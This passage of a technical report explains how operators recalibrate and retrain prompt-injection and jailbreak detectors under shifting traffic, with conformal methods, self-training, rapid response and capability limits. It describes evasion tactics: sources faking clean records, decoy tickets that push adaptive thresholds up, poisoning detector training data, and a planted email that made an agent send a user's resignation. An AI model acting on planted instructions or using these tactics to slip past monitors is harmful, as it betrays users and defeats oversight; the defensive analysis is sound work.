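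Kumar and Sahaym tried the cost rule on their own filter. They had calibrated the filter on sets in which 34% of the retrieved documents were poisoned, but tested it on sets where the share ranged from 9% to 75%. In one test with padded medical documents, the calibration error was 0.47. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, the cost-based threshold made the same decisions as a threshold of 0.5. Five of those had r = 1, where the two thresholds are identical. Scores close to 0 or 1 can have the same effect, because any threshold between them gives the same decisions. Where more scores fell in the middle, the cost rule reduced the estimated harm by 38% in one legal test and 44% in one medical test.

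They also adjusted the threshold to each source's record:

threshold for a source = 1 / (1 + r × k)

A source with no record has k = 1. Confirmed attacks raise k, up to a maximum of 20, and a clean record lowers it, down to a minimum of 0.25. At r = 20, the threshold is 4.8% for a source with no record, 16.7% for the most trusted sources and 0.25% for the least trusted. Unlike a threshold based on each source's false-positive rate, this one gets stricter for sources that have supplied more attacks.

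An attacker can exploit a lenient threshold for sources with clean records by supplying harmless documents for months. In a simulation, a source with a long clean record lost its advantage only after 19 of its documents were confirmed as poisoned, or three under a different assumption about how common attacks are. The system updates only on confirmed attacks, so an attacker whose documents go unnoticed keeps the advantage indefinitely.

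### Weighted conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use calibration scores to set a limit with a guaranteed average error rate. The ordinary quantile rule is close to the simplest version, and its guarantee fails when the traffic changes. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) restores it by giving each calibration example a weight:

weight = how common such an input is in the new traffic / how common it is in the calibration data

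The weights of 1.4 and 0.6 in the company's example are a simple case, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also explains the method with two groups. The full method also gives a weight to the input that the detector is about to classify, which makes little difference with thousands of calibration examples. When the change doesn't come from known sources, the operator has to estimate the weights, for example with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones, and errors in that estimate weaken the guarantee.

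The method needs labels for the calibration examples but none for the new traffic. This makes it tempting to reweight the old calibration set instead of labelling a new one. Suppose the old set of 2,000 chunks happened to include 20 tickets, or 1%, and tickets now make up 30% of the traffic. Each ticket gets a weight of 30, and every other chunk about 0.7. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting makes the result less reliable, as if the sample were smaller. A common estimate of the effective size is:

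effective number = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

The effective sample size here is about 210 instead of 2,000. The problem is worse for a strict threshold, because each ticket carries 1.5% of the total weight, which is more than the entire 1% allowance. The threshold therefore has to be higher than all 20 ticket scores, and a single unusual ticket could determine it.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one group has a weight of about 21. Error bounds based on the largest weight are then as loose as they would be with a calibration set 21 times smaller. Like the ordinary quantile rule, weighting meets its target only on average. The paper shows that a stricter target can give a guarantee for the threshold in use, much as the Neyman-Pearson rule does when the traffic hasn't changed.

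Weighting relies on two assumptions, one of which, as *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, is that every kind of input in the new traffic had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. If the old set contains no tickets, weighting can't make up for their absence, so a completely new source always needs a fresh sample.

The other assumption is that only the mix of inputs has changed, and that the same input would still get the same label. A new company policy on a subject can change those labels. Weighting by source alone also requires harmless chunks within each source to score as they did before, and a new chunk length can change those scores. Weighted calibration is therefore best for correcting the proportions of sources that the company has already sampled well.

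### Adaptive conformal inference

A different approach is to let the threshold adjust itself after launch. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) doesn't assume that the old and new traffic are related in any particular way. It replaces the fixed target α with a working target αₜ and updates it after each observed outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errorₜ)

For the detector, the error is 1 if it flags a benign chunk and 0 if it lets one through. The step size γ controls how fast the working target moves. With α = 1% and γ = 0.001, one false alarm lowers the working target from 1% to 0.901%, which raises the threshold. Each benign chunk that passes raises the target by 0.001 percentage points, so 99 of them cancel one false alarm.

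Adding up the updates shows why this works. After T benign chunks:

average false-positive rate = α + (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T

The working target can't fall much below zero, because at zero the detector stops flagging anything and the target starts to rise again. With these settings, the average rate after T chunks can therefore exceed 1% by at most 11/T, however the traffic has changed. After 11,000 chunks, that limit is 0.1 percentage points.

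Every step requires a label, but few labels require reading a chunk, because unflagged chunks can again count as benign. If the company samples 1,000 chunks a day at random, someone has to read only the ten or so that the detector flags. Reaching 11,000 chunks takes 11 days and about an hour of reading in total.

The step size is harder to choose. With a small γ, the threshold adapts slowly to a new source, while a large γ makes it swing after a few false alarms. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a later version that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently done better. This version still needs the true label each time. Part of the original theory requires the calibration scores to stay fixed. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution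 Shifts* (2022) calls this problematic, because recent data should update those scores when the traffic changes.

A more basic problem for an attack detector is that the method controls the average false-positive rate over time but puts no limit on missed attacks. It can meet its target by flagging far too much one week and almost nothing the next. An attacker could also push the threshold up by filing hundreds of harmless tickets that look like injections before sending a real one. The company should therefore allow automatic changes only within a narrow range, such as 2.2 to 2.5 in the example, and replay its attack set at the upper end before turning automatic changes on. If the threshold reaches the end of the range, that is a reason to repeat the full procedure.

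## When a new threshold is not enough

Resetting a threshold changes which scores trigger an alarm, but not the scores themselves. A new threshold is enough if the detector still scores attacks higher than benign inputs. If it scores both alike, no threshold can separate them, and the operator has to change the detector or limit the damage a missed attack can do.

### Two ways to miss an attack

Suppose a detector's threshold is 0.70 and it produces these invented scores:

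| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ten benign chunks | 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.30, 0.62 |
| Five attacks from family A | 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.55, 0.58 |
| Five attacks from family B | 0.06, 0.11, 0.18, 0.24, 0.28 |

The detector misses all ten attacks, but for different reasons. Every attack in family A scores higher than nine of the ten benign chunks, so the AUROC is 0.90. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 would catch all five and flag one benign chunk. Tehabsim and colleagues call this an operating-point failure.

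The detector does not reliably rank Family B's attacks above benign chunks. The attack scores higher in only 24 of the 50 possible attack-benign pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. To catch all five attacks, the threshold would have to fall to 0.06, where the detector also flags nine of the ten benign chunks.

A new threshold can't always repair an operating-point failure either. If the company can't accept one false alarm in ten, the threshold has to stay above 0.62, and the detector goes on missing family A. A useful test is therefore to calculate the false-positive rate that the operator would have to accept for each family:

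1. Choose a detection rate, such as 80%.
2. Find the highest threshold that catches this share of the family's attacks.
3. Measure the share of recent benign inputs that score at or above it.

In the example, catching 80% of family A requires a threshold of 0.48, which gives a false-positive rate of 10%. Catching 80% of family B requires a threshold of 0.11, which gives a false-positive rate of 70%. Random guessing would give a rate of about 80%, so the detector is barely better than chance on family B. If a family's false-positive rate is within the permitted limit, the operator can reset the threshold. If it is slightly above the limit, the operator can decide whether the extra false alarms are acceptable.

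Both failures appear in Tehabsim and colleagues' results for SAA, the jailbreaks that add a suffix to a harmful request:

| Detector and model | AUROC on SAA | SAA caught at a nominal 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 0.586 | 0% |
| HiddenDetect, Llama-3 | 0.090 | 0% |

HiddenDetect's AUROC of 0.090 means a random benign prompt outscored a random SAA prompt 91% of the time. MTK ranked SAA well on both models. On Llama-2, lowering the threshold just enough to catch every SAA prompt would add about 22,000 false alarms per million benign inputs. The scores bunched just below the threshold. If they had followed two equally wide bell curves with the same AUROC, MTK would have caught more than 70% of the attacks with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

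A new threshold can raise a detector's F1 score without fixing the problem. When Fomin tested probes on datasets left out of their training, the threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. On BIPIA, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 raised F1 by 17 points, but the AUROC was only 0.655. About 95% of the BIPIA examples are attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 0.98. The operator should check the false-positive rate before concluding that recalibration has worked.

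### What recalibration costs

Restoring an acceptable false-positive rate can greatly reduce detection. With its threshold set on curated Dolly prompts, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve families, but it also flagged 23.6% of harmless prompts from real users. Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated it on real user prompts for a 5% false-positive rate, and average detection fell to 57.0%. The other detectors lost less:

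| Detector on Llama-2 | Dolly threshold | Recalibrated to 5% | Recalibrated to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

Recalibration did not change MTK's scores. MTK could never have caught 96.5% of these attacks at a 5% false-positive rate on real traffic, so that figure came partly from flagging too much. Recalibration can also raise detection when the old threshold was too strict. On Mistral, HiddenDetect had flagged only 2.6% of harmless prompts, and recalibrating it raised average detection from 3.7% to 9.4%.

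The average also doesn't show large differences between families, like the one between AutoDAN and Zulu prompts above. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, each on the same four models. In 11 of the 16 combinations, the detector caught fewer than 20% of the prompts in at least one large family, even though it ranked that family well, with an AUROC of 0.85 or more.

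A second detector can sometimes fill such a gap. On Llama-3, the perplexity filter caught every SAA prompt at a measured false-positive rate of 1.0%, while MTK caught almost none at 3.2%. Flagging a prompt when either detector does would catch all the SAA attacks with at most 4.2% false positives. The filter works here because SAA suffixes are unusual text. At the same threshold, it caught an average of only 16% across the twelve families, so many fluent attacks would get past it.

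### Changing the reference examples

Some detectors can change their scoring without any retraining of a language model. At each layer of the model, MTK sorts the harmless and malicious prompts in its reference set by distance from the new prompt and calculates the average position of the k nearest harmless ones:

average position = (k + 1)/2 + average number of malicious references ahead of each

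If k is 2 and the order is harmless, malicious, malicious, harmless, the harmless references are in positions 1 and 4, so their average position is 2.5. Adding a malicious reference between them raises the average to 3. MTK then measures how far these averages depart from the normal pattern across the layers, so a prompt with more malicious neighbours doesn't automatically get a higher score.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 malicious references with SAA examples that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They recalibrated the threshold to 5% each time:

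| Model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other families, before | Other families, control | Other families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

Each figure is an average over three reference sets, so the starting rates differ from those for the single set above.

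On Llama-3, the change fixed the SAA problem but lowered detection of the other eleven families by almost six points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common each attack is. If the other families are all equally common, overall detection improves once SAA makes up more than about 5.5% of attacks.

On Mistral, the change lowered detection of both SAA and the other families. The SAA drop is weak evidence because the control also lowered SAA detection, to 35.7%. But the control can't explain the drop from 47.2% to 9.5% on the other families. An operator who tested only SAA on Llama-3 and then made the same change on Mistral would have lost most of the detector's protection.

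Small flaws in the reference data can also affect a detector's measured performance. Three malformed entries among the malicious references for Llama-2 often ranked close to SAA prompts, and the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the set contained more of them. Replacing them with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC. Formatting errors therefore accounted for part of the detector's good result on SAA, and an operator who fixed them would have to validate the detector again.

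### Retraining on a detector's own labels

Retraining changes the scoring more thoroughly, but it usually needs new labels. Piet and colleagues tested a cheaper method, self-training, in which the detector provides the labels itself:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the operator trains the detector on them.
2. The detector labels every prompt from the following week.
3. The operator adds these prompts to all the earlier ones and retrains the detector.
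4. The new detector labels the next week's prompts, and the cycle repeats.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, the same as weekly retraining with human labels. In the last month, the unchanged detector missed 5.5% of jailbreaks, while the self-trained one still missed 0.3%. Monthly retraining did equally well.

Self-training works when attacks change slowly, because the current detector can still recognise most of the new ones. If each week's version of a jailbreak shares most of its wording with the last, the detector labels the second version correctly and learns from it, which helps it recognise the third. By the tenth week, little of the original wording may be left, but the detector has trained on the versions in between, unlike one trained only on the first.

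The method depends on the first detector being good enough. Piet and colleagues varied the setup and measured detection at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Setup | No retraining | Self-labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| Smaller model | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Training only a classifier on top of the model | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

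Most of these results come from a single run, so the differences of about one point between the first two columns could be due to chance. The gaps of two to five points between self-labels and human labels in the last three rows are less likely to be due to chance. Retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about saved money but lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8%.

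Self-training would probably work less well for the company's document assistant. About one in six prompts in Piet and colleagues' dataset is a jailbreak. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, the detector would wrongly label about 20 of the 19,650 benign prompts as attacks, compared with almost 3,900 correctly labelled jailbreaks. The company's million daily chunks contain only 100 attacks. At the same false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate, its detector would label about 1,090 chunks as attacks, 1,000 of them wrongly. Retraining on those labels would teach it to flag more harmless text. The company could still use the detector's benign labels, which are almost all correct, but people should check the chunks it labels as attacks.

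### Sudden changes and poisoned training data

Self-training can make detection worse when a completely new attack technique appears. If the detector catches 12 of the first 100 attacks, the other 88 enter its training data as benign examples. The next version may give such attacks even lower risk scores. Piet and colleagues didn't retrain a detector on attacks like these, but they expect self-training to fail when change is this abrupt.

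Attackers can also tamper with the data used to retrain a detector. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that corrupting about 1% of this data could make the detector flag harmless prompts or miss attacks. Operators should therefore limit how many training examples can come from one user, review new examples before retraining, and test each new version on the frozen core before using it. They should check false-positive rates by source and subject as well as overall, because damage in one small group may barely change the overall rate.

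To catch what self-training misses, Piet and colleagues propose adding the automated jailbreak test described earlier, which did much better than the detector on GCG and AutoDAN. The test measures what a prompt does to a model, so new wording alone isn't enough to evade it. Its performance stayed constant over the ten months without retraining.

On the main dataset, the test performed worse than the detector. It caught only 81.5% of all jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%, largely because it skips jailbreaks that produced no harmful answer. Some false alarms came from harmful requests that the small test model answered without a jailbreak, and others from harmless answers containing words such as "wound". The test also missed some GCG and AutoDAN attacks because the software couldn't separate a nonsensical suffix from the harmful request.

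These errors make the test poorly suited to labeling training data automatically. When Piet and colleagues used it to recheck everything the detector had passed, overall detection rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, while the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.1%. The test is more useful for finding candidates that a person can confirm and add to the training set. Because it runs only after the model has answered, it can't stop the first attack, though it can help stop the next one.

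### Learning from a few examples

A newly confirmed attack may provide too few examples to retrain a detector. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) addressed this by asking a language model to write variants of each observed jailbreak. They tested six jailbreak strategies, with up to 1,000 attempted variants for each, and trained a detector on the variants and benign prompts.

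With only one observed example of each strategy, the retrained detector cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions of the strategies by 93.6%. Across both kinds of attack, the average success rate was about 12% when the researchers retrained the detector on repeated copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% when they used the most variants of those examples.

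These results show how well a detector can learn a technique that someone has already noticed. The altered versions were still based on the six known strategies, so the 93.6% doesn't apply to a completely new strategy. Peng and colleagues also warn that rapid response may be inadequate when a single harmful answer can do serious damage, because the first successful attack comes before the update. Rapid response is more suitable when each failure does little harm, or when an attacker needs many successful exchanges.

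After retraining, Peng and colleagues reset the threshold to keep the share of refused prompts at its original level. Otherwise, the detector might have caught more attacks just by flagging more prompts overall. The benign refusal rate rose only slightly, though this may be partly because they trained and tested on benign prompts from the same collection, WildChat.

Every retrained detector needs a new threshold, even if its scores still range from 0 to 1. Suppose 1% of benign chunks scored at least 0.70 before retraining, and 1% score at least 0.30 afterwards. Keeping the threshold at 0.70 would miss every attack that scores between 0.30 and 0.70, although a threshold of 0.30 would catch them and still flag only 1% of benign chunks. The operator should therefore repeat the reset procedure with attacks that weren't used in retraining.

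### How developers refresh their defences

Developers have adopted similar methods. Huang and colleagues report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses rapid response in its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly concern chemical, biological and similar weapons. When Anthropic introduced these safeguards in 2025, it expected people to find new jailbreaks and planned to detect them and keep improving its defences. Anthropic says its safeguards plan combines rapid response with real-time classifiers, later monitoring and payments to people who report weaknesses. In 2026, it said that meeting the ASL-3 standard had led it to develop increasingly accurate input and output classifiers.

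OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar cycle for prompt injections against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which can read web pages and act on a user's behalf. OpenAI trained a language model to search for successful attacks. This model tries an injection in a simulator and revises it based on how the agent responds. It found techniques that hadn't appeared in OpenAI's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

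In one example, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI used attacks found in this way to train a new version of the agent and improve the safeguards around it, then released the new version to all Atlas users. OpenAI can also put techniques seen in real attacks through the same process.

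OpenAI not only refreshes the detector but also retrains the model it protects, which few operators who buy a model from a supplier can do. OpenAI describes the process but gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so readers can't tell how much protection the update adds. Sangfor's largely automated updates are a closer example for an operator who controls only the detector.

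### Why different training methods may not help

Retraining with a different method is less promising than retraining with better data. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making probes work better on unfamiliar datasets, such as giving small datasets more weight or removing signals that identify a prompt's source. These methods' effects on overall results ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points, far too little to close the 8.4-point gap Fomin had found with Llama-3.1-8B.

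Removing the source signals raised detection by 21.4 points on a set of injected emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on attacks in tool outputs. MTK's reference set involved a similar tradeoff between groups of attacks. Fomin didn't try every setting, so a better method may exist. Still, an operator with limited time should first collect confirmed attacks and benign examples from the source that causes the problem. Piet and colleagues' results with human labels show that new data can help a lot.

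### When neither remedy works

Sometimes the detector fails even after retraining and a new threshold. Suppose the company retrains its detector for the ticketing system, but the detector still catches only half of the instructions that change the model's task, and the company requires at least 60%. The company then has to rely less on detection.

One option is to have people review each ticket once, before it enters the index. If customers file 400 tickets a day and each takes a minute to read, this takes less than seven hours a day. Reviewing chunks after retrieval would take far longer. If 30% of the million chunks retrieved each day come from tickets, reading all of them at thirty seconds each would take 2,500 hours a day. Reviewers could save time by reading only tickets with borderline scores, but they would miss attacks that score like ordinary text. They will also make mistakes, especially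 if they read thousands of harmless tickets between attacks.

The company can also restrict the source by indexing only staff replies and leaving out customers' messages. This would make it harder for outsiders to get an injection into the index, though staff replies sometimes quote the customer's message, so the software would have to remove those quotations too. The assistant would lose some useful information, but it could still link employees to the original ticket without passing its text to the model.

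If the company needs the full tickets, it can limit what the assistant may do after reading them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to concentrate on reducing the impact of prompt injections because it may never be possible to prevent them completely, according to Tech Digest. For the company, that could mean:

- The assistant can answer questions about tickets but can't send emails, change files or open web addresses.
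- It can search only the documents that the employee asking the question is allowed to see.
- It has no passwords or access keys for other systems.
- An employee must approve the exact text and recipient before anything leaves the company.

Atlas has some comparable limits. OpenAI advises people to use the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require logging in, and to give it specific instructions instead of asking it to do whatever an email requires. The agent normally asks for confirmation before it sends an email or completes a purchase. Fortune (2025) describes a "Watch Mode" that helps users stay aware of the agent's actions on sensitive sites. These measures still depend on people paying attention, so removing an ability the assistant doesn't need is safer than asking for approval each time.

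Limits on actions don't stop a poisoned document from causing the assistant to give an employee a false answer. To guard against this, the assistant should show the passage it used and its source, and important answers should require a second source that the same outsider couldn't have edited, so two tickets from one customer wouldn't count. For questions about payments or safety procedures, the company could exclude tickets and let the assistant answer only from documents its own staff have approved.
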